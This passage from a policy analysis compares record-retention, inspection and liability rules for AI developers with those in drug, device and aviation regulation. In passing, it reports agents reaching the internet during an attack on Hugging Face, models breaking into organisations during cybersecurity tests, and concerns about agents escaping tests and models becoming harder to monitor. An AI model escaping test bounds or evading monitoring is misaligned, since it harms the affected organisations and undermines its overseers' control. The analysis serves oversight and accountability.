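| US chemicals: other people's allegations | 5 years | The company first learns of the allegation |

Four of these periods last ten years, but they have very different effects. An EU drug company cannot discard the safety data on a medicine it still sells, because the period has not started. An American carmaker counts the ten years separately for each record, so in 2027 it can destroy a 2017 complaint about a stalling engine. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so many cars outlast the records of complaints made when the cars were new. In 2015 Congress told the regulator to raise the carmakers' period from five years to ten.

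The retention period often depends on how long the product lasts, as it explicitly does under the US device rule. A hospital may use an infusion pump for ten years, and investigators may need to compare a failure in the last year with one in the first.

Some harms also appear long after exposure. Asbestos cancers often take more than 30 years to develop, which helps explain the long retention period for chemical workers' records. American doctors prescribed the hormone DES to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made the drug, and by the time a daughter fell ill, often nobody had the records to establish which one had supplied her mother. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let women in this position sue the main manufacturers for damages in proportion to each company's market share.

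Time limits on lawsuits also affect how long records are needed. Since 1985, EU law has generally ended a manufacturer's strict liability ten years after it puts a product into circulation. The device rule fits this limit well. A patient who receives the last pump sold has up to ten years to sue, and the manufacturer must keep the technical file for the same period.

Developers often replace foundation models within a year or two, but what people make with them can last much longer. If a model writes faulty code for a hospital's booking system in 2027, the code may still be running in 2037. The retention period should therefore also reflect how long people rely on a model's work.

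### Periods in AI law

| Rule | Record | Length | Starting event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years | The developer places the model on the market |
| Code of Practice, systemic risk | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years | The developer places the model on the market |
| Code of Practice, systemic risk | Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years | Date of the document or the incident, whichever is later |
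| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years | The provider places the system on the market or puts it into service |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Operating logs | At least 6 months | Not stated |
| California, New York and Illinois | Unredacted originals | 5 years | Not stated |
| Illinois | Unredacted audit report | 5 years | The developer stops deploying the model |

The Code's ten-year period starts when the model is released, regardless of how long the developer keeps offering it. The transparency chapter, in the copy on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, sets the same end date for keeping every earlier version of the documentation. Since later versions of a model legally count as the same model, a developer that released a model in March 2027 and replaced its documentation in January 2037 would have to keep the replaced documentation for only two more months,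 until March 2037.

The AI Act generally requires developers outside the EU, even those that have not signed the Code, to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for the same ten years after the model's release. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

The Code sets no clear retention period for some of the most useful records. In the safety chapter reproduced by the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the ten-year rule follows a list of technical descriptions. The duty to keep track of key decisions comes after that rule and has no stated period. A developer could argue that it may discard the record of why it released a model long before the description of the model's architecture. A cautious company would keep both for the same time.

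The five-year rule for unredacted originals has the same wording in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill. None of these clauses specifies when the five years begin. The most natural starting point is publication, but a developer could also count from the day it wrote the document, which might be months earlier.

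New York's original bill avoided this problem. According to the New York State Senate, a large developer would have had to keep its unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as it deployed the model plus five years. Morrison Foerster explains that Illinois applies the same rule to audit reports. If a model stays in use for eight years, its developer must then keep the audit reports for at least five more, but could already have discarded a redacted framework from the first year.

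### One model, several expiry dates

Suppose a developer releases a model with systemic risk on 1 March 2027 and withdraws it on 1 March 2029. On 1 February 2029, the model contributes to a serious injury. The developer finishes its last document on the incident on 1 June 2029.

| Record | Rule | Earliest date for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation and evaluations | Code | 1 March 2037 |
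| Technical file | EU device rule, if it applied | 1 March 2039 |
| Incident notes from 1 February 2029 or earlier | Code | 1 February 2034 |
| Final incident document | Code | 1 June 2034 |
| Incident file | US device rule, if it applied and the model's expected life was two years | 1 February 2031 |
| Log of the incident, in a high-risk system | AI Act | 1 August 2029, unless the developer has put it in the incident file |
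| Unredacted originals published on release | California and New York, counting from publication | 1 March 2032 |

The device rule requires the developer to keep the technical file two years longer than the Code does, only because the device rule counts from the last sale. If the developer kept the model on the market until March 2032, the device rule's end date would move to 2042, while the Code's would remain 2037.

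The dates for lawsuits come from the EU's new product liability directive. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will probably cover this model. An injured person normally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation also ends ten years after the maker placed the product on the market, here on 1 March 2037, unless the person has already started proceedings. If an injury took so long to appear that the person could not sue within ten years, the limit is 25 years, here 1 March 2052.

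Someone who understood at once what had happened would have to sue by February 2032, while the incident file still existed. But suppose the model gave a clinic's software the wrong dose for a patient, who learned only in 2035 that an AI model was involved. The patient could still sue until March 2037, although the Code would have let the developer destroy the incident file in 2034.

Under the directive, a substantial modification, including one made through an update, also starts a new ten-year claim period for the modified product. If the developer had substantially modified the model on 1 March 2028, claims over the new version could continue until March 2038, a year after the Code's period for keeping the documentation had ended.

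Counting the Code's periods from withdrawal would remove most of these gaps. The developer would then keep the documentation until March 2039, and a ten-year period for incident files would end on the same day. Withdrawal is still an imperfect starting point for downloadable models, because people can keep using their copies. Under the Code's definition, monitoring after release ends when the developer retires the model from the market, so an injury caused by an old copy in 2031 might never be recorded.

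Keeping every record until 2052 for the few injuries that appear late would be excessive. A developer could easily keep test results and technical descriptions that long because, unlike conversations, they take up little space and contain few private details.

### Limits on keeping personal data

Chat logs are usually personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the developer can link them to an account. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and often mention relatives who never agreed to have their information recorded. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs the data for the purpose it is processing it for, and gives people the right to have it erased in many circumstances.

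That right has exceptions, including for data that a company needs to meet a duty under EU law or to defend a legal claim. These exceptions fit an incident file well, since the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents. Keeping everyone's conversations for five years in case one becomes important is much harder to justify. The Code cannot justify it, because the Code is voluntary and its five-year rule applies "without prejudice to Union law".

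The EU's Court of Justice has rejected blanket retention in another field. In 2014 it annulled a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years. The judges objected that the duty covered people with no connection to serious crime. Later rulings let authorities investigating such crime order companies to preserve particular data quickly. The privacy objection to keeping all chat logs is stronger, because they contain what people wrote, whereas the telecoms records showed who had contacted whom. However, the court has not ruled on blanket retention for product safety, which is a different purpose from policing.

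### The order to preserve deleted chats

A lawsuit can override a company's deletion rules, as a 2025 court order against OpenAI showed. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and feared that OpenAI was deleting the evidence.

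On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It now had to keep them for ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many business API customers, but not for Enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements.

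OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI stored the data separately and said only a small legal and security team could access it.

The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats. The duty stopped on 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the news organisations had identified. The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million older conversations with identifying details removed. In January 2026, Stein confirmed that OpenAI must hand over the sample.

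The plaintiffs could use a sample of chats to study how often ChatGPT copied articles, so they probably did not need months of everyone's deleted chats. If OpenAI had kept a documented sample and had a way to freeze selected records, it could have offered the court a narrower alternative from the start. But a sample would be much less useful to someone trying to prove what a chatbot told a particular person.

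### Short periods with exceptions

Airlines already combine short and long retention. A cockpit voice recorder normally overwrites its oldest sound, but after a serious accident US rules require the airline to keep the recording for at least 60 days, or longer if investigators ask. A developer could divide its records in a similar way:

| Records | Suggested period |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations that the user has deleted | 30 days; at least six months for logs of high-risk systems |
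| Conversations that a user, filter or reviewer has flagged | Two years, once a person has confirmed the flag |
| Everything connected with a suspected serious incident | Frozen until the investigation and any lawsuit end, and for at least ten years after withdrawal |
| Configuration records, test results and counts without personal details | At least ten years after withdrawal |

Some companies already keep different types of records for different lengths of time. Under its 2025 consumer rules, Anthropic normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it could keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them, and it could keep those systems' scores for up to seven years.

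The main reason to keep records for only a short period is that nobody can steal, misuse or demand a deleted conversation. Cost is a minor reason. At the prices and volumes used earlier for a service that handles a million agent tasks a day, storing five years of compact text logs would cost about $58,000 a month.

However, a developer may delete the evidence before it notices the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six-month minimum may end before anyone notices a slow attacker. In the fictional fraud against Hartmann Timber, the thief planted a false account number on 9 October. If the next invoice had arrived in May, the company would have found the payment in its log but might already have deleted the October entry that explained it.

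The solution in that case is to keep the record of each item's origin for as long as the agent keeps the item. The memory entry would still point to the email that created it, even after the rest of October's log was deleted.

Records from a developer's own tests should be kept longer from the start, and two years would be a sensible minimum. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, but OpenAI did not find the decisive evidence until 20 July, 55 days later. Under a 30-day rule, the May entries would already have been deleted. Test logs also contain few customer secrets, so there is little privacy reason to delete them quickly.

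Flags also create a privacy problem. About seven in eight flags from the suicide-risk classifier described earlier would be wrong. Without a human check, the developer would mistakenly keep some of the most sensitive chats on its service for two years, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. With a check, an employee would read the chats, which many users would dislike even more. A developer could reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers only the flagged passage and deleting unconfirmed flags after 90 days.

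Developers cannot flag harms that nobody has thought to look for. Keeping a small random sample of conversations, with names removed, would help them find the common ones. A sample of 10,000 conversations should contain about 100 examples of a fault that affects 1 per cent of conversations, but it has a 99 per cent chance of containing no examples of a fault that affects one in a million. Developers depend on complaints to find rare harms, so they should preserve the relevant records as soon as they receive a credible complaint, before anyone decides whether the model was at fault.

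The freeze should cover the person's conversations, the configuration and any related alerts, but not other users' chats. It should last at least until the developer has resolved the incident. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved when the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Switching off the model might not meet that definition by itself.

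### Whether to keep old weights

US and EU rules generally require drug makers to keep samples of each batch until at least a year after its expiry date, so that a laboratory can retest them if patients fall ill. A model's weights are the closest equivalent, but neither the Code's retention clauses nor the three state laws require a developer to keep them.

Documents cannot fully replace the weights. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need access to the system itself as well as logs and documentation. With the old weights, investigators could run the kind of repeat test described for the Hartmann payment, rather than only read in the documentation that the model had passed its tests. The injured person's lawyers could also use the weights to check a developer's claim that the answer was a freak result.

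Model weights are cheap to store. Storing those of a trillion-parameter model costs around $40 a month, or $4,800 over ten years, and a developer with 50 released versions would pay about $240,000 over the same period. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to old models and the possible welfare of the models.

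Running an old model is harder than storing it. Besides the model itself, the developer needs the rest of the configuration used at the time, the tool responses from the log, and eventually a way to run the old serving software on newer chips. A developer should rerun a few standard conversations once a year and compare the results with those from release. Otherwise it may not discover that its archive doesn't work until after a lawsuit starts.

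Every archived copy of a model can also be stolen, and a model that its developer withdrew as dangerous may be among the most attractive targets. The developer can keep the copy encrypted and offline, and require two people to unlock it. Rerunning the model would then take longer, but a delay of a few days matters little in an investigation that begins years after the event.

Keeping old weights can also conflict with other people's rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that some models contain personal data and that a regulator may order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. In the lawsuit that led to the preservation order, *The New York Times* also asked the court to order models trained on its articles destroyed. A duty to keep weights would therefore need an exception for such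 orders, preferably one that lets investigators finish examining any open incident before the developer deletes the weights.

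## Who may see the records, and what happens when they are missing or false

A company that expects no one to check its records can let them go out of date or falsify them. Product regulators therefore send inspectors to check that the records are accurate, and courts can penalise a company that fails to produce evidence. AI laws grant only some of these powers, and officials have barely begun to use them.

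### Inspecting drug and device makers

FDA officers may enter a drug or device factory at any reasonable time after showing their credentials and handing over a written notice. At a device factory, they usually ask for the complaint log, choose a sample and follow each complaint through its file. In the infusion pump case, an inspector would check when the nurse called, who decided that the injury was serious and whether the report reached the FDA within 30 days. The inspector might also check the repair invoices against the log, which is incomplete if a pump came back with a missing dose limit and nobody opened a complaint.

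The inspector lists any faults on a form, and the company normally has 15 business days to answer. If the answer is poor, the FDA can send a public warning letter or ask a court to stop production. Refusing entry is an offence. Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to treat drugs as adulterated if the factory that made them refuses or delays an inspection, which makes them illegal to sell even if nothing is wrong with them.

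In the EU, national inspectors visit drug companies to check how they handle reports of harm, and grade what they find as critical, major or minor. In 2012 British inspectors discovered that Roche held about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme that nobody had assessed for possible side effects, including about 15,000 concerning patients who had died. After the reports were assessed, EMA concluded that they did not change the balance of benefit and risk for Roche's medicines. Analysts searching the official databases could not have noticed the problem, because the reports were not in them.

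### MER/29 and the falsified animal tests

In April 1960 the FDA approved MER/29, a cholesterol drug from the William S. Merrell Company, which applied to sell thalidomide a few months later. Merrell's application stated that four of the eight rats in one study had died, when in fact all eight had. A California appeals court found in 1967 that the company had also invented body weights and blood results for dead rats, as if they were still alive and taking the drug. In a monkey study, a supervisor told a laboratory technician, Beulah Jordan, to replace the figures for a sick monkey that had taken MER/29 with those of a monkey that had not. She refused to sign the result and later left the company.

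About 400,000 Americans took the drug. Some developed cataracts, lost their hair or suffered severe skin damage. Early in 1962 Jordan's husband told the story to a man in his carpool who worked for the FDA. Inspectors went to Merrell's laboratories that April and compared the notebooks with the application, and Merrell withdrew the drug within days. The company and three of its scientists pleaded no contest to criminal charges in 1964. The fines came to $80,000, far less than patients' lawsuits cost the company, and the scientists received six months' probation.

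The inspectors succeeded because they had a tip and the original notebooks still existed. SB 53 allows AI developers to delete the transcripts of their safety tests. If a developer did so and then published a false summary of a test, California's inspectors would have nothing to check the summary against.

Employees now have better ways to report problems. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, if their work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. An engineer from another team who saw altered scores would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel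 for firms that build on other companies' models.

### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission uses four main powers over foundation model developers, acting through the AI Office:

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an API or to its source code, and appoint independent experts to help |
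| 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover, while one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose fines for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as for breaking the Act's main rules, but it must show intent or negligence. Stan notes that refusing to answer is enough for a fine.

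An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the detailed procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules on how developers must provide access to a model, how the Commission selects experts, and how companies may see the file against them and respond to preliminary findings.

Since August the Commission has been able to require access, where previously it relied on developers to give it voluntarily. Before the change, IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

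However, Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's office and inspect its files, as the FDA can at a factory and the Commission can in a competition case. The AI Office has to ask for a record, so it must know or guess that the record exists, and the developer's staff decide what counts as an answer. An inspector at Roche, by contrast, could find a database nobody had mentioned.

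### The first requests, and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

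Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

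Euractiv reports that if a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about its models' break-ins at three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by Euronews said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them. The companies had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

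The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises this account from a Commission spokesperson.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings, although some newspapers have called these questions an investigation. It said it was still assessing the two companies' replies. Proceedings could begin in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The same sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission could ask whether the developers'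 risk files covered the possibility of an agent escaping from a test, and what staff had decided to do about it, without having to show that the attacks were reportable serious incidents. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers this, because it exempts research.

The Commission has not named the companies that received the August requests, and neither the full questions nor the answers are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company supplied raw logs or a ten-page letter, or what was wrong with the documents that the AI Office rejected. Some secrecy is reasonable while officials are gathering evidence. But other developers would learn what counts as a sufficient answer if the Commission later published the questions and a summary of the faults it found.

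### Checking what developers declare

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as figures for computing power and test results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

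A developer calculates its own total for training compute, but the AI Office can check that total against other figures on the Code's documentation form. Training a conventional language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. If a developer reports 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total should be about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A declared total of 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would match those figures.

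But suppose the form also shows 600,000 chip-days of training, on chips that usually perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the hardware could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice what the developer declared. A failed run or idle chips may innocently explain the difference, but the AI Office can now ask the developer to account for it.

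A developer that altered all its figures consistently would pass this check. To catch it, officials would need records from someone else, such as the cloud company's invoices or the data centre's electricity bills. They can check test results more directly by rerunning the tests on the model.

Developers also choose what to measure, so verification can't settle everything. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still partly define the key terms of the rules the AI Office is enforcing, including what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. A company could choose an easy test and report every score truthfully. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. That would help outsiders compare companies, but a regulator would still need a standard for deciding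 which choices are unacceptable.

### Audits and redactions in the American states

Illinois will rely on private auditors rather than government inspectors for the annual audits that begin in 2028. A private auditor can spend weeks with a company's systems, which few state officials could do, but relying on private auditors has a well-known weakness.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years, although a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, regularly audited its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and employees hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.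 The EU's new device regulation, adopted that year, requires a surprise audit at least once every five years.

An auditor who only reads an AI developer's published framework and interviews the people who wrote it would be easy to mislead. A useful audit would begin with a random sample of safety tests and trace each published score back to the raw outputs. It would also search staff messages for incidents that were never recorded in the incident file.

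The public sees less than the auditor, because California lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. For example, it might publish "exact filter thresholds removed, because attackers could use them", and a reader could judge whether that reason is plausible. A reader would learn almost nothing from "confidential business information", though a developer might argue that this description meets the rule.

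Nobody outside the company routinely checks these explanations. A judge who doubts that a document is secret can read it in private, and a state official could likewise read a sample of the redacted passages. The trade secret argument is strongest for training methods and filter settings, which competitors or attackers could use. It is much weaker for a bad test score, because disclosing it would mainly embarrass the company.

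### When evidence is missing in court

An injured person has no power to inspect a developer, so they need a court's help to see its records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The same rule applies to AI models that other companies build into their products.

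The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. The company may have to compile scattered data into a document the court can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who may read a file.

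If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot told a patient to take ten times the right dose, and the model's developer refuses to hand over its error rates for medicines. The patient no longer has to show what was wrong with the model.

American federal courts give the injured person wider access to a company's files before trial, but are more cautious about drawing conclusions from missing evidence. In 2014 a jury in Louisiana ordered Takeda and Eli Lilly to pay $9 billion in punitive damages over the diabetes drug Actos, after hearing that Takeda had lost or deleted the files of dozens of employees. The judge later cut the sum to about $37 million. Under a federal rule in force since December 2015, a judge may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable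 to the company only if the company destroyed it to keep it from the other side.

| What happened to the evidence | EU directive | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it and refuses a court order | Presumption of defect | Penalties up to losing the case |
| The company deliberately destroyed it because of the lawsuit | Probably a failure to disclose; national courts will decide | Jurors may assume the worst, or the company may lose the case |
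| The company carelessly lost it after it could foresee a lawsuit | Unclear | Only measures to repair the disadvantage to the other side |
| The company deleted it on schedule before any dispute | No presumption for this reason alone | Normally no penalty |
| The company never recorded it | No presumption for this reason alone, unless the law required the product to log it | Normally no penalty, though failing to test may be negligent |

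The last two rows matter most for foundation models. The EU's presumption applies to evidence that the company has, so a developer with no error rates for medicines has nothing to disclose. Another clause may still help the patient. It requires the court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient can show that a defect is likely. The directive's preamble also treats a product's lack of legally required logging functions as a breach of safety rules, which can itself lead to a presumption of defect. That should make the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems more useful to injured people once those rules apply.

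Only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the attack on its servers. The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI in fault-based claims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by its withdrawal and the case for a new European proposal.

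### Records as evidence against their author

The most serious objection to record-keeping duties is that they discourage companies from looking for faults, especially the most dangerous ones. A company must record any fault it discovers, and an injured person's lawyer may later read that record. The duty therefore increases the legal risk of looking for faults without increasing the risk of not looking.

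The fear is realistic. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of an American asbestos company, wrote that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Lawyers obtained his correspondence in the 1970s and used it against the industry for decades. In September 2025 former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

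To see how the incentive works, suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that its model gives teenagers dangerous advice. A proper test costs $1 million, and repairing the fault would cost $30 million. Leaving the fault in place would cost $20 million in lawsuits if the company did not know about it, and $100 million if its own files show that it knew.

If the company doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million. If it tests, it will repair any fault it finds to avoid the larger lawsuits, so its expected cost is $1 million + 0.2 × $30 million, or $7 million. The company therefore saves $3 million by not testing, while the teenagers keep getting the advice.

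Lawmakers can respond by requiring the test, so that the company pays the $7 million and repairs the fault. Under drug law, for example, a company cannot sell a drug without first running trials. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but leaves other developers much freer. A duty to test also works only for dangers that somebody has identified. OpenAI had no release test for flattery before its GPT-4o update, and no regulator had asked for one. If the law does not specify the method, a company can also choose a test that is unlikely to find much.

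Liability rules can help with dangers that nobody has listed. If damages came to $60 million whether or not the company knew about the defect, not testing would cost it $12 million on average, while testing would still cost $7 million. The EU directive moves in this direction by imposing liability without fault. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because it chose not to look. American courts have likewise held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, notably in a 1973 asbestos case. The objection still largely holds where punitive damages depend on what a company knew.

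Penalties for missing records can also make testing worthwhile. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping testing must exceed $3 million, so if inspectors catch one gap in ten, the fine must exceed $30 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be enough for any company with turnover above $1 billion, if the AI Office found the gap and imposed a fine close to that maximum. But regulators can penalise a gap only where the law specifies what the file should contain. Penalties also give people a reason to invent the missing data, as Merrell did for its dead rats, so inspectors have to compare the file with raw data.

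Protecting people who report problems makes it easier for them to be honest. The choice of organisation to receive the reports also matters, as NASA's confidential scheme for pilots shows. The aviation regulator started the scheme in 1975 but soon realised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could punish them, so it handed the reports to NASA. The scheme's protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A foundation model developer's staff could similarly report to a body that has no power to fine their employer.

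Protecting companies is harder, because if courts could never see the result of the developer's test, the company could find the fault, decline to spend $30 million on repairs and face the same $20 million in lawsuits as before. The teenagers would be no safer. A 2005 US law takes a better approach for hospitals. They can send their analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, and people who sue generally cannot obtain those analyses, though the patient's medical record remains available. For AI, lawmakers could protect an engineer's frank account of why a safeguard failed, while leaving the test scores, logs and release decision available to courts.

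The FDA's new quality rules, by contrast, ended an exemption for device makers' internal audit reports in February 2026. Until then, inspectors did not routinely read these reports, partly so that companies would audit themselves honestly. If internal audits become vaguer over the next few years, that would be good evidence for the objection.

For models with systemic risk, the best answer to the objection is a duty to test for known dangers, backed by large fines. Reporting schemes are more useful for dangers nobody has listed, because an employee may notice one before a regulator thinks to require a test. Neither does much about a company that avoids research on a common but unspectacular harm, such as wrong advice about medicines, from a model not classed as having systemic risk. Liability that applies regardless of what the company knew works better in that case, but European courts have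 not yet applied the new directive to an AI model.

### Enough staff to read the files

Regulators can collect far more information than they read. In 2014, one employee at the US vehicle safety agency first screened every consumer complaint, about 330 a day, according to a 2015 audit by the transport department's inspector general. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves less than 90 seconds each.

The AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe. Whether that is enough depends on how thoroughly they check the files. Suppose 15 developers each send four full or updated Model Reports a year. If two people need three weeks to read each one properly, the 60 reports take 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time staff, which the AI Office can manage. If repeating the main tests took four people another eight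 weeks per report, the office would need about 44 more staff, more than its whole safety team.

It could instead verify one report in five, chosen at random, with about nine people. Developers would not know which reports it would check, so they would have to prepare all of them carefully. The team would still need time for incidents, information requests and legal proceedings, and a dispute with a large developer could occupy many of its members for months.

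Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The Commission's Scientific Panel, most of whose members work in universities, can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The alert allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model or ask for safety measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss of control and whether people can still monitor new models. But its members have other jobs and cannot replace permanent staff who know a company's systems.

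Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has done something similar since the late 1970s. It normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. They see ordinary work as well as prepared presentations, and would be more likely than a distant official to hear about an undocumented test. The regulator moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

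Most of the companies concerned are in the United States, where EU officials have no right of entry. The FDA has no right to enter foreign drug factories either, but they admit its inspectors because it can block imports from a factory that refuses. The EU could make resident inspectors a condition of selling the most capable models in Europe, but it would need new legislation and probably American cooperation.
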